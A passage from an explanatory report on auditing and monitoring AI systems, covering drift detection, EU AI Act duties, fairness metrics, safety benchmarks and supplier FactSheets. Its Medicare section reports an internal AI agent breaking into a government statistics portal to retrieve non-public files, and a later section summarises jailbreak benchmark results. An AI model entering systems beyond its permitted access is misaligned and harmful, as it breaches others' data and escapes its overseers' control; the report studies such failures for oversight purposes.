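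The choice of reference period matters just as much. Suppose the shares had moved from the January figures to the March ones in equal steps over 15 months. An analyst who compared each month with the one before would never have seen an index above 0.001, while one who compared each month with the original period would have seen the index climb to the same 0.13.

### False alarms

A weekly test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in one week out of 20 on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. A vendor that tracks ten statistics this way can expect 26 false alarms a year. People who have investigated that many false alarms may check the next one less carefully.

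Weekly tests are rarely quite independent. If every week's data are compared with the same January sample, and that sample happened to be unusual, week after week will look different from it and the vendor will get a long run of false alarms. Because false alarms cluster in this way, the chance of at least one is somewhat lower than the 93% for independent tests.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the 52 tests and run each at about the 0.1% level, which keeps the yearly risk of a false alarm below 5%. This makes the tests less sensitive, because a typical statistic must now be 3.3 standard errors from its expected value to raise an alarm, instead of 1.96. Alternatively, the analyst can keep the 5% level but act only on alarms in two consecutive weeks. That cuts the yearly risk to about 11% but delays action by at least a week.

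Monitoring has no natural end, though, so it often makes more sense to choose how long the system should run between false alarms on average. A test at the 1% level gives one about every two years. A cumulative sum makes better use of the same allowance. Each week the analyst adds the amount by which the statistic exceeds a small tolerance, resets the total to zero if it turns negative, and raises an alarm when it passes a limit. Random ups and downs mostly cancel out, but a small lasting shift builds up. Suppose a shift moves the weekly statistic by one standard error. With a false alarm about once every three years, a pair of cumulative sums, one for each direction, detects the shift after about 8 weeks on average, while a threshold on single weeks takes about 25. (The betting test for auditors is less suitable here, because the stake would have dwindled during the months before the fault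 appeared.)

### When the correct answer comes late or never

None of these methods can show whether the scores are right. In the example, the index would be 0.13 whether the new language model gave higher scores to similar applicants or the employer attracted better ones. The index also doesn't reveal that people with long career breaks are getting much lower scores, because they are too few to change the share of applicants in each band by much. It can even be zero while the service shortlists the wrong people. This would happen if the employer turned a telephone job into a travelling sales job, but the same sort of people applied and got the same scores.

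To detect a change of this kind, an analyst needs correct answers to compare the scores with. In hiring, these are only available months later, when managers review the new employees, and never for rejected applicants. The employer could interview a few rejected applicants picked at random, without telling the interviewers the applicants' scores. If the interviewers would have hired 4 out of 40, an estimated 10% of the service's rejections are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 24%. This estimate is imprecise, but statistics on CVs could not have provided it. Complaints and recruiters' decisions to overrule the service are available sooner, but they only cover cases that somebody noticed.

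Hospitals are better placed, because they usually find out who fell ill. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of the patient-record software that Epic sells to US hospitals, predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Researchers outside the company tested the first version before 2025. They mostly measured how well it ranked patients who developed sepsis above those who did not, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the scores ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital could not have known where in this range the model fell without checking it on its own patients.

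Epic then developed a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems, where it scored between 0.82 and 0.92. This is clearly better, but results still varied a good deal between institutions, and most alerts were false. A model can score well and still produce mostly false alerts because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients develop it, and a model flags 16 of them along with 15% of the other 980. That makes 147 false alerts, so only about one alert in ten is correct. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model locally and find ways to silence some of the alerts.

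Even with good records, it can be hard to tell whether a prediction was correct once people have acted on it. If a doctor treats a flagged patient early and prevents sepsis, the alert will look like a false alarm in the hospital's data.

### Continuous auditing and findings that lapse

A vendor that monitors its own service chooses the statistics and the thresholds, and can choose ones that rarely flag a problem. In continuous auditing, an auditor sets the criteria and receives the evidence automatically as the system runs. Brundage and colleagues propose running these automated checks constantly and assessing governance and security in depth once or twice a year.

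Under their proposal, findings would lapse when stated conditions no longer hold. Each certification would name the model version, the safety configuration and how users access the system, and would define which changes are material enough to require a new evaluation. The company would warn the auditor of changes in advance. After a material change, the certification would be flagged or downgraded until reviewed. A simpler variant gives every certification an expiry date.

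For the screening service, a finding might hold until 31 December at the latest, and only while the service used one named language model, one version of the vendor's instructions and a cut-off of 60, and the PSI of the scores stayed below 0.1. It would therefore lapse on the day in March when the supplier swapped the model, weeks before enough people with career breaks had applied for anyone to see the fall in their shortlisting rate. This depends on the supplier announcing the swap. Otherwise, the vendor's best chance of noticing is the fixed set of CVs, though version records in the supplier's documentation would also help.

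It is hard to decide which changes are material. Brundage and colleagues point to similar arrangements in information security and aviation, but they acknowledge that AI systems may change far more often than products in those industries, that their behaviour can shift gradually, and that there is no agreed threshold for re-certification. If every edit cancels a finding, the vendor will hardly ever have a valid one, and customers will learn to ignore the warnings. But a vendor allowed to decide which edits matter will count few of them as material. A workable compromise might be to rerun a short set of tests after every change and call the auditor back only when the results move by more than an agreed amount. Continuous access is also expensive. Brundage and colleagues guess that their two highest levels of assurance, which require it, would cost several million dollars a year.

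### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires some monitoring of high-risk systems such as the screening service. Both the provider (the vendor, in the example) and the organisation using the system must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. The provider must also follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use.

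These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. That July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including logging. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation also replaced a planned compulsory template for the monitoring plan with guidance, which the European Commission must publish by 2 September 2027.

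The amendment did not postpone the articles on monitoring after release and on incident reports. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a tracker of technology laws, treats them as binding since 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk were postponed, so it is unclear how a regulator could enforce the two articles before those rules apply. A hiring system already on the market before December 2027 is exempt from the Act's high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. If public authorities use the system, however, it must comply by August 2030. Once a system is covered, a "substantial modification" may require a new conformity assessment, according to the European Commission. A legal assessment can therefore lapse when a system changes, as audit findings can, and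 someone must likewise decide which changes count.

Providers must report a serious incident to the national authority once they have established that their system probably caused it. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73* sets a limit of 15 days after the provider or the user becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first. Before telling the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could hide the cause. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a hiring system could qualify.

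All these deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of the incident. A provider that monitors badly may stay unaware for months without missing a deadline, so the reporting duty does little without the monitoring duty.

### From action to disclosure: the Medicare breach

An incident in 2026 shows how long it can take to become aware of a problem. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files.

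OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 29 days later. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, 97 days after it happened.

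Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the delay in reporting utterly unacceptable. He called the impact relatively minor because the agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for both the unauthorised access and its response.

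More than half of the 97 days passed before OpenAI noted the breach. The review later found the evidence, so it must have existed all that time, and the failure was in checking the records. Automated checks for agents that probe systems they have no permission to enter might have raised an alarm within hours, though across billions of runs even a tiny false-alarm rate would leave analysts with an enormous amount to read. The 29 days OpenAI took to send its email after recording the breach were a simpler failure. That is almost twice the European limit of 15 days, although the limit would not have applied because it covers high-risk systems on the EU market and this was an internal agent. Auditors of a company's released products would probably also have missed the breach because the agent was internal.

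### The privacy cost of logs

Better logs make monitoring easier but put more personal information at risk. A logged CV contains a name, an address and a work history, and may reveal an illness or a religion. An agent's log can expose more, because it may include anything the agent read. A complete log of the Medicare session would presumably contain copies of the non-public files.

How much data a vendor needs to keep depends on what it wants to check. The PSI requires only the number of applicants in each score band, which identifies nobody. To track the shortlisting rate of people with career breaks, the vendor needs one extra yes-or-no entry per applicant, and no names. It needs the CV itself only to investigate an individual complaint or to rerun old applications on a new model. The vendor could keep the counts indefinitely and delete most CVs after a fixed period, with tight control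 over who can open the rest. It could not then properly investigate a complaint that arrived after the relevant CV was deleted. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is short if audits are annual.

Monitoring for discrimination creates a sharper conflict, because an analyst cannot compare ethnic groups without knowing or estimating who belongs to which. The European Union's 2026 amendment lets providers and users of AI systems process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access, document why they needed the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. They also may not let other parties see the data, which, read literally, would exclude an outside auditor. The auditor would then have to write the calculation,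 have the vendor run it, and trust the result.

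## Standard metrics for trustworthiness

Two auditors can get different results for a trustworthiness metric, such as the impact ratio, from the same data. In the earlier invented example, the screening service selected 400 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 150 of 500 in group B. An auditor who counts everyone who applied gets an impact ratio of 0.75. Suppose another auditor excludes the 200 applicants in group A and 125 in group B who lack the work permit the job requires, none of whom the service selected. The selection rates are then 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio is 0.80. Only the second ratio passes the four-fifths rule, though neither auditor has made a mistake.

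A standard prevents such disagreements by fixing the details in advance. For the impact ratio, it would define who counts as an applicant, what counts as selection and which groups to compare. It would also set how many months of data to cover, how small a group can be and how to treat applicants whose group is unknown. If the language model's scores vary from run to run, the standard would specify whether to use one run or the average of several. Finally, it would list what to report, such as the counts behind each rate, the margin of error and the version of the service.

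Standards for testing language models are still at an early stage. In April 2026, Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for benchmarking (running a fixed set of test questions) and red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults). The standard is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

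*Ethical AI Governance* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) reviewed 34 papers on ways to score the trustworthiness of AI systems. It found that the criteria differed even between similar industries using similar methods. The most common approaches were conceptual, meaning that they lacked implementation details or were untested. The fully automated methods mostly dealt with fairness, for which researchers have many formulas, but someone still had to decide what was fair in each case.

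### From a word to a threshold

The earlier tests of the screening service measured fairness as equal selection rates, or as equal scores for CVs that differ only in name. "Fair" could also mean that qualified applicants have the same chance of being selected whatever their group. An auditor might choose this definition if the employer's main worry is losing good candidates.

One metric is the false negative rate, which is the share of qualified applicants that a CV-screening service rejects. To calculate it, the auditor has to know who is qualified. Performance reviews can help, but they cover only the people the employer hired. Recruiters can judge the CVs instead, but they may share the bias the auditor is looking for.

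The auditor also needs a threshold. Suppose the standard allows the false negative rates of two groups to differ by up to five percentage points. If each group has 2,000 qualified applicants a year, the service can reject 100 more qualified people from one group than from the other and still pass. Somebody has to decide whether 100 is acceptable, because no calculation can show that, and the applicants and the vendor might choose different numbers.

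Researchers who propose metrics usually leave others to decide what result is good enough. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical properties from 257 computing papers. Only 26.9% came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those papers discussed where to set the threshold. Some criteria were too vague to apply, such as the rule that a good explanation should be "stable", which didn't specify how stable. For fairness, the usual criterion was equality between groups. Real systems rarely achieve this, so practitioners use rules of thumb instead, such as the four-fifths rule.

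### Whether a metric measures what its name says

Construct validity is how well a metric measures the property it is supposed to measure. It differs from reliability, which means getting the same result when repeating the measurement under the same conditions. An auditor could reliably count the fairness courses that a vendor's staff have taken, but the count would be a poor measure of whether the vendor's service treats applicants fairly.

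A less obvious example comes from *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov et al., 2024), which translates the EU AI Act into a set of benchmarks for language models. The Act requires that users be able to interpret the output of a high-risk system. No method for interpreting large language models was practical enough, so the researchers measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 60 right, it is off by 20 percentage points. The metric averages such gaps over all levels of confidence. Calibration is useful to know, but the screening service could be perfectly calibrated even if nobody could work out why it rejected a particular applicant. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that the metric misses some aspects of interpretability.

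Their "transparency" score has a similar problem. It includes tests of general knowledge, reasoning and programming, because the Act requires providers to document what a system can do. A model can therefore raise its transparency score by getting better at writing code.

*AILuminate* (2025) describes another example, a safety benchmark by MLCommons, an independent organisation that develops tests for AI. A model passes the questions on medical, legal, financial and electoral matters if it declines to give advice or adds a disclaimer. Evaluators ignore whether the advice is true, so a model can pass with wrong advice about a drug dose if it also suggests seeing a doctor, and fail with correct advice that lacks a disclaimer. This rule makes grading far easier, but readers might reasonably take a good grade for "specialized advice" to mean that the advice is good.

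An auditor can check a metric's construct validity by testing whether it agrees with other measures of the same property and whether it predicts the harm that people care about. The second check seems to be very rare. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced. The metrics can still be useful, since a rough indicator may be the best available. But it would help to name each metric after what it measures, so that a buyer sees "calibration" on the report instead of "interpretability".

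### Why fairness metrics conflict

Even valid, well-standardised metrics can conflict, and for fairness the conflict is a matter of arithmetic. It involves four quantities:

- the base rate *p*, the share of applicants in a group who are qualified
- precision, the share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified
- the false negative rate (FNR), the share of qualified applicants the service rejects
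- the false positive rate (FPR), the share of unqualified applicants the service shortlists

Any three of them determine the fourth:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR)

To see why, take a group of *N* applicants. The service shortlists *Np*(1 − FNR) qualified people. For each of them, the shortlist also contains (1 − precision)/precision unqualified people. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of unqualified people on the shortlist. Dividing that number by the *N*(1 − *p*) unqualified applicants gives the false positive rate.

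Suppose that the service has a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both groups, but that 50% of applicants in group A are qualified and only 20% in group B. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the numbers are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified applicants | 500 | 800 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 100 | 40 |
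| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The vendor can truthfully claim that shortlisted people are equally likely to be qualified in both groups, and that qualified people are equally likely to be rejected. A critic can truthfully reply that an unqualified person in group A is four times as likely to get an interview as an unqualified person in group B. The service also selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so its impact ratio is 0.4, well below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

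Equalising the false positive rates shifts the disparity to precision. If both error rates were 20% in group B as well, the service would shortlist 160 qualified and 160 unqualified people from that group, a precision of 50%. Employers might then learn to distrust shortlisted applicants from group B. When base rates differ, precision and both error rates can be equal across groups only if the service never shortlists an unqualified person.

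The same arithmetic led to the dispute over the tool for predicting reoffending that ProPublica analysed. The journalists objected to the unequal false positive rates, while the tool's maker replied that its predictions were about equally precise for Black and white defendants. The two sides disagreed about which kind of equality mattered, so better measurement could not have settled the dispute.

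A standard that requires one of these metrics favors one definition of fairness over the others. It might be better to make auditors publish the counts for each group, as in the table, so readers can calculate all of these metrics. The counts still depend on who decided which applicants were qualified. If recruiters underrate people in group B, the group's true base rate is above 20% and the service is rejecting good applicants whom the table lists as unqualified.

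### What researchers have chosen to measure

Fairness accounts for 46.4% of the measures that Rismani and colleagues collected, followed by transparency (21.1%), privacy (14.2%) and trust (10.6%). Dignity, solidarity, responsibility and four other principles account for most of the rest.

The survey also recorded which part of a system each measure examines. The model is examined by 57.3% of measures, the output by 42.6%, the user's interaction with the output by 25.4%, and the data by 16.2%. These shares overlap because a measure can examine several parts. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), citing the survey, reports that only 3% of measures target the full system. That would be about two dozen measures, and 15 of them concern sustainability, such as total energy consumption, so hardly any measures in the survey assess how a complete system treats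 people.

This matters because the same fault in a model can do very different amounts of harm. In the example, the screening service takes four points off applicants with minority names. If the cut-off is 60 and few of these applicants would otherwise have scored between 60 and 64, the fault changes few decisions. If a fifth of them would have, that fifth lose their place on the shortlist. A measurement of the model gives the same result in both cases. Measuring components is still useful for finding the cause of a fault, and whole systems are difficult to audit for reasons to do with the supply chain.

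*Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems* (Rismani, Davis and colleagues, 2025) counts measures that researchers had proposed, which may differ from those that auditors use. The papers it covers date from 2011 to 2023, so it misses most work on today's language models. Except for a few on energy and emissions, those papers did not discuss how to use their measures for long-term monitoring.

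Several organisations maintain catalogues from which an auditor can pick metrics. *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared some of them and found that those of NIST and the OECD concentrated on models and had no metrics for accountability. The paper proposed 11 of its own, such as whether an organisation has defined who is responsible for what. Most have yes-or-no answers, which are easy to compare but do not show how well an organisation does something.

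### Combining scores

Designers of a scheme that measures several properties have to decide whether to combine the results. Suppose system X scores 0.9 for fairness, 0.9 for privacy and 0.3 for robustness, while system Y scores 0.65 for all three. X has the higher average, 0.70 against 0.65, but Y has the higher minimum, 0.65 against 0.3. The geometric mean, here the cube root of the product of the three scores, penalises a low score more than the average does but less than the minimum does. It puts Y slightly ahead, 0.65 to 0.62.

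An average lets strength in one property compensate for weakness in another, which makes less sense when each property is essential. A hospital would not accept software that leaks patients' records, even if it were unusually fair. Using the lowest score instead avoids this problem but ignores every other result, and with 20 noisy tests the lowest score is likely to be partly bad luck.

The ranking also depends on the weights. Y overtakes X if robustness counts for more than about 42% of a weighted average. Designers often give every property the same weight. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, for example, describes an index of leading models that averages four scores. Equal weighting is a judgement that each property matters equally, and it assumes that the scales are comparable. A privacy score of 0.9 might mean that 10% of attempts to extract personal data succeeded, and a fairness score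 of 0.9 that one group's selection rate was nine tenths of another's. There is no obvious reason to treat these as equally good.

### AILuminate

MLCommons' safety benchmark, AILuminate, grades chatbots on how often they give harmful answers. The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards such as violent crime, self-harm, hate and privacy violations. Some prompts ask for harmful material directly, and others use simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. A group of language models judges whether each answer breaks the rules. MLCommons keeps the official prompts and the exact make-up of this group secret so that developers cannot train their systems to pass, but this also means outsiders cannot examine the group for errors.

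The grade depends on a comparison with a reference system. *AILuminate* defines this using models that anyone can obtain and that have fewer than 15 billion parameters, or weights. MLCommons takes the two that do best on the benchmark and uses the worse of their two scores. If the reference breaks the rules in 2% of its answers, or 240 out of 12,000, the grades are as follows:

| Grade | Rule | Violations out of 12,000 |
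|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers | 0–12 |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | 13–120 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 121–359 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate | 360–719 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 720 or more |

Every grade except Excellent is relative to a reference, so it can change even if the system doesn't. A chatbot with 240 violations is Good against this reference. If better small models later halve the reference rate, the same chatbot becomes Fair. This pushes developers to keep improving, but each grade needs to be reported with its date and the reference score.

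The main source of error is the jury. MLCommons designed it to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so it wrongly flags many harmless ones. *AILuminate* argues that comparison with the reference largely corrects for this, because the jury makes the same mistakes there, but the correction is incomplete. Suppose the jury catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A system with 100 real violations then appears to have 209, and a reference with 200 appears to have 298. The system should be graded Very Good for its true ratio of 0.5, but is graded Good because the measured ratio is 0.70. A flawless system would appear to have 120 violations and could not be graded Excellent. The paper acknowledges that the margin of error can span more than one grade.

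MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for models from 2024, which their makers have since replaced. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the small open model Gemma 2 9B received a grade of Very Good, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro received Good, and no system received Excellent. MLCommons has since published results for French as well as English.

Critics' main objection is that the benchmark is too easy, because each test is a single prompt and a single answer, whereas a determined attacker keeps trying. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) argues that single-turn benchmarks, including AILuminate, understate the risk from persistent attackers, though Cisco also sells AI security products. MLCommons' own paper, *AILuminate*, supports the objection with a preliminary study in which the company PRISM Eval had a program refine its attacks, and their success rate rose from 8% to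 78% in fewer than five steps.

MLCommons has responded with a second benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The draft version repeats the safety test with these prompts. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that 35 of 39 text models received a lower grade under attack. The average safety score fell by about 20 percentage points. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* does not name the models, so buyers cannot yet use these results to choose between them.

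### COMPL-AI

To build COMPL-AI, Guldimann and colleagues derived technical requirements from the AI Act's ethical principles and found benchmarks for as many requirements as they could. Each benchmark produces a score from 0 to 1. To test whether a model admits to being an AI, for example, they asked it 74 straightforward or misleading questions and recorded how often it correctly denied being human. They then averaged the scores at each level, up to an overall score, using a simple average because the Act does not rank its requirements.

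In 2024 they tested 12 models, whose overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84. Four of them show how much the method of combining scores matters:

| Model | Robustness and safety | Privacy and data | Transparency | Fairness and diversity | Society and environment | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
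| Llama 3-70B | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

Mistral-7B averages 0.72 but scores only 0.40 for robustness and safety. The privacy and society scores raise every model's average but barely affect the ranking, because they are nearly identical across models. Without those two scores, Mistral-7B would average 0.55 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.74. When models are compared by their lowest score, Llama 3-70B ranks slightly above Claude 3 Opus. That difference is too small to mean much, especially as the researchers could not run every benchmark on the commercial models and left the missing ones out of the averages.

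The high privacy scores are also doubtful. All 12 models got full marks for protecting users' privacy because the benchmarks detected no memorised personal data in any of them. These scores may reflect weaknesses in the benchmarks more than good privacy protection in the models, and Guldimann and colleagues themselves describe existing privacy tests as often simplistic and brittle. Every model scored 0 for traceability because none came with a built-in watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written.

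An average is also an odd way to summarise legal duties, because a company that breaks one requirement of the Act is in breach however well it meets the others. Guldimann and colleagues state that the scores have no legal force and that ranking models was not their aim. The current software documentation, *COMPL-AI* by ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, nonetheless advertises a public leaderboard, 23 benchmarks and plans for more. In a press release, LatticeFlow AI used the framework to identify "compliance gaps" in small models by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which did well on avoiding toxic language but badly on cybersecurity and bias.

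### AI Verify and the Fraunhofer catalogue

Singapore's AI Verify covers the organisation as well as the model. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* sets out 11 principles, including fairness, security, accountability and human oversight. Each principle has desired outcomes, processes for achieving them, and documents to prove that the processes took place. A vendor, for example, might state that it tests every release for bias and attach the test reports. Software tests supplement these checks. Singapore launched the scheme in 2022 and extended it to generative AI in May 2025.

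AI Verify produces a summary report instead of a grade. The report describes how far a company's practices match the framework and where they could improve. Readers can see what each company did, but they cannot use the report to rank two products. The AI Verify Foundation also ran a pilot in 2025 in which companies had specialist firms test their generative AI applications. More than 30 organisations took part.

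Companies can fill in the process checks themselves, so unless an outside auditor checks the answers, a report may be no more independent than any other first-party audit. Documents can also show that a bias test took place without showing that it was a good one. McCormack and Bendechache point out that questionnaires are slow to complete, and that companies may lack information about the outside data their systems use. The vendor would lack such information for every question about how the supplier trained the language model. But a questionnaire can cover matters that no automated test can, such as whether anybody has the authority to switch the service off.

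In 2021, the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS published an assessment catalogue that goes further in adapting the audit to the system. Xia and colleagues list it among the efforts that offer concrete criteria. The catalogue covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, security, and data protection. The assessor first rates how much damage a failure in each area could do. For the screening service, fairness would rate high, while physical safety would hardly matter. Where the potential damage is high enough, the developer sets measurable targets, documents how it has met them, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. Finally, the assessor considers conflicts between areas, such as when better protection of personal data makes bias harder to detect.

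The catalogue does not add up points, so a strong result for transparency cannot make up for a failure on fairness. But its assessments are hard to compare, because two developers can set different targets for similar products and two assessors may disagree about whether an argument is convincing. Each assessment also produces a long document about one application, which few buyers will read.

### One grade or several

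*AILuminate* makes a practical case for a single grade. Many people have to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a system, and lack the expertise to interpret a dozen metrics. If nobody combines the results for them, they will do it themselves, probably giving too much weight to whichever result the vendor mentioned. A published formula at least applies the same weights to every product, and makes it harder for a vendor to advertise only its best result. A grade that no system has yet earned also gives developers something to aim for.

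However, the same weights don't suit every buyer. A school may care most about sexual content and a bank about privacy, yet both would see the same grade. A grade also makes small differences look large when two systems fall just on either side of a boundary, and developers competing for a high grade have a reason to neglect whatever the grade doesn't measure. MLCommons addresses some of these objections by publishing a separate grade for each hazard. A scheme could also set a minimum for every essential property and calculate an average only for systems that meet them all. With a minimum of 0.5, system X would fail on robustness and receive no average.

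The most common mistake may be to apply a grade to a question it does not cover. The OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0* points out that AILuminate can test either a bare model or a system complete with its filters. A grade for the supplier's language model is therefore not a grade for the vendor's service. The benchmark also does not cover bias. An employer could reasonably use the grades to avoid a model that readily helps with crimes, but even a grade of Excellent would not be evidence that the screening service treats applicants fairly.

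## FactSheets and other supplier documentation

The vendor of the invented screening service knows things that a grade for its language model can't show, such as which jobs it designed the service for, how it tested the service and which version of the model it uses. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a paper by IBM researchers, proposed that suppliers of AI services give customers this kind of information in a standard document called a FactSheet.

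### Declarations by suppliers

FactSheets are modelled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a supplier's written assurance that its product meets stated requirements. Industries such as telecommunications and transport use these declarations. They are often voluntary, and the supplier runs the tests itself, whereas a certificate requires a third party. In the US, for example, manufacturers can often declare for themselves that a consumer product meets the safety rules, but an approved laboratory has to test children's products.

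Arnold and colleagues wanted FactSheets to be voluntary at first, so that suppliers and customers could work out what to include. They expected competition to spread the practice. If customers cannot tell good services from bad ones, they will not pay extra for quality, and suppliers have little reason to provide it. A supplier with a convincing FactSheet can stand out, which pressures its competitors to publish one too.

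A FactSheet describes a complete service because that is what customers use. A speech translation service, for example, may combine separate models for recognising speech, translating text and speaking the result. A service can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe on its own. In the screening service, even an excellent language model will misjudge applicants if the PDF extractor drops every second page of their CVs. Customers also tend to be software developers, who often know less about machine learning than the data scientists who built the service, so they need a document that explains the service in a standard way.

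The questions in a FactSheet fall into five groups:

- purpose: what the service does, who should use it and for which tasks
- performance: how the supplier tested the service, the results, and whether any third party has tested it
- safety: known risks, bias, consent, explanations of the output, and drift
- security: how someone could attack or misuse the service, and how the supplier protects data
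- lineage: which data and methods the supplier used to train the models, and when it last updated them

A supplier can also answer "N/A" or "Proprietary".

Under the versioning rule, a supplier may add test results to a FactSheet but never remove any, and must start a new version whenever it changes the service. Suppose the vendor adds the results of a paired test to version 1 in February, and they show the four-point gap between names. When the vendor switches to the new language model in March, it must start version 2, but an auditor can still use version 1 to find out what the vendor knew in February.

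A vendor can get around the rule by running tests privately and recording only the good results. It can also make a trivial change to the service, start a new version without the bad result, and show customers only that one. Keeping old versions therefore helps most when somebody other than the vendor has copies. Arnold and colleagues imagined posting FactSheets automatically to a shared ledger that nobody can alter, such as a blockchain.

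### A sample FactSheet

Arnold and colleagues filled in FactSheets for two fictitious services, one of which verifies fingerprints. A user enters an identification number and places a finger on a sensor, and the service checks whether the print matches the one on file. A lock manufacturer could use it to control entry to call centres.

The fictitious supplier tested the service on FVC2002, a public collection of fingerprints. A stricter matching threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine users. When the threshold is set to accept 1% of impostors, the service rejects 6.0% of genuine users. When it is set to reject every impostor in the test, the service rejects 12.4% of genuine users. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, both are 3.7%. In a call centre with 500 employees, a 6.0% rejection rate would mean that about 30 people fail at their first attempt each morning.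 The supplier doesn't state which threshold the live service uses, so a buyer cannot tell which error rates to expect.

In other answers, the supplier admits that the service works less well for children and for people who have done manual labour, and not at all for people without fingerprints. It also admits that anyone the service harms has no means of redress, and that no third party has tested it. But it answers "Proprietary" when asked how it trained the models, when it last updated them and how it monitors drift.

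Comparing the answers reveals further problems. FVC2002 is both the test collection and part of the training data. The supplier says it tested on prints held back from training, but a reader cannot check this. Even if it did, prints from one collection may resemble each other more than they resemble those of a new customer's staff. To look for bias, the supplier tried the service on its own employees and other office workers in the building. This group probably includes few manual labourers, who the supplier already knew were at a disadvantage. The supplier also names six metrics but gives results for only five. These may be slips in a made-up example, but an auditor could follow up similar gaps in a real FactSheet.

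### What developers found hard

*Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* (Hind, Houde and colleagues, 2019) describes a follow-up study at IBM in which nine developers were asked to complete a FactSheet based on 39 sample questions. Six of them later tried a version with ten questions and still found it difficult and time-consuming.

Developers quickly forgot what they had done. In one case, it took several hours over two days to reconstruct how a data scientist had transformed a table of 25 columns and 1,000 rows, even though the data scientist was still available to help. Some developers worried about revealing trade secrets or facts that would reflect badly on their work.

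Most developers assumed that bias would not be a problem and marked the question as not applicable, even when the researchers' follow-up questions showed that it could be one. Hind and colleagues warn that even a developer who knows about bias metrics may state that the data contain no protected characteristics without looking for features that correlate with them. The screening vendor could truthfully write that it never asks for applicants' ethnicity, and leave out that it collects their names and addresses.

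Developers also did not know who would read the FactSheet. A tester and a regulator need different facts, and a developer who knows a model well tends to leave out what a newcomer needs. Human resources and finance were exceptions, since the readers there are known in advance. Some financial companies have separate teams that describe a model to a particular regulator in about 100 pages.

### The seven-step method

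Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, in *A Human-Centered Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (2021), tried to solve this problem by starting with the readers. Their method has seven steps:

1. Ask the people who will read the FactSheet which decisions they have to make and what they need to know.
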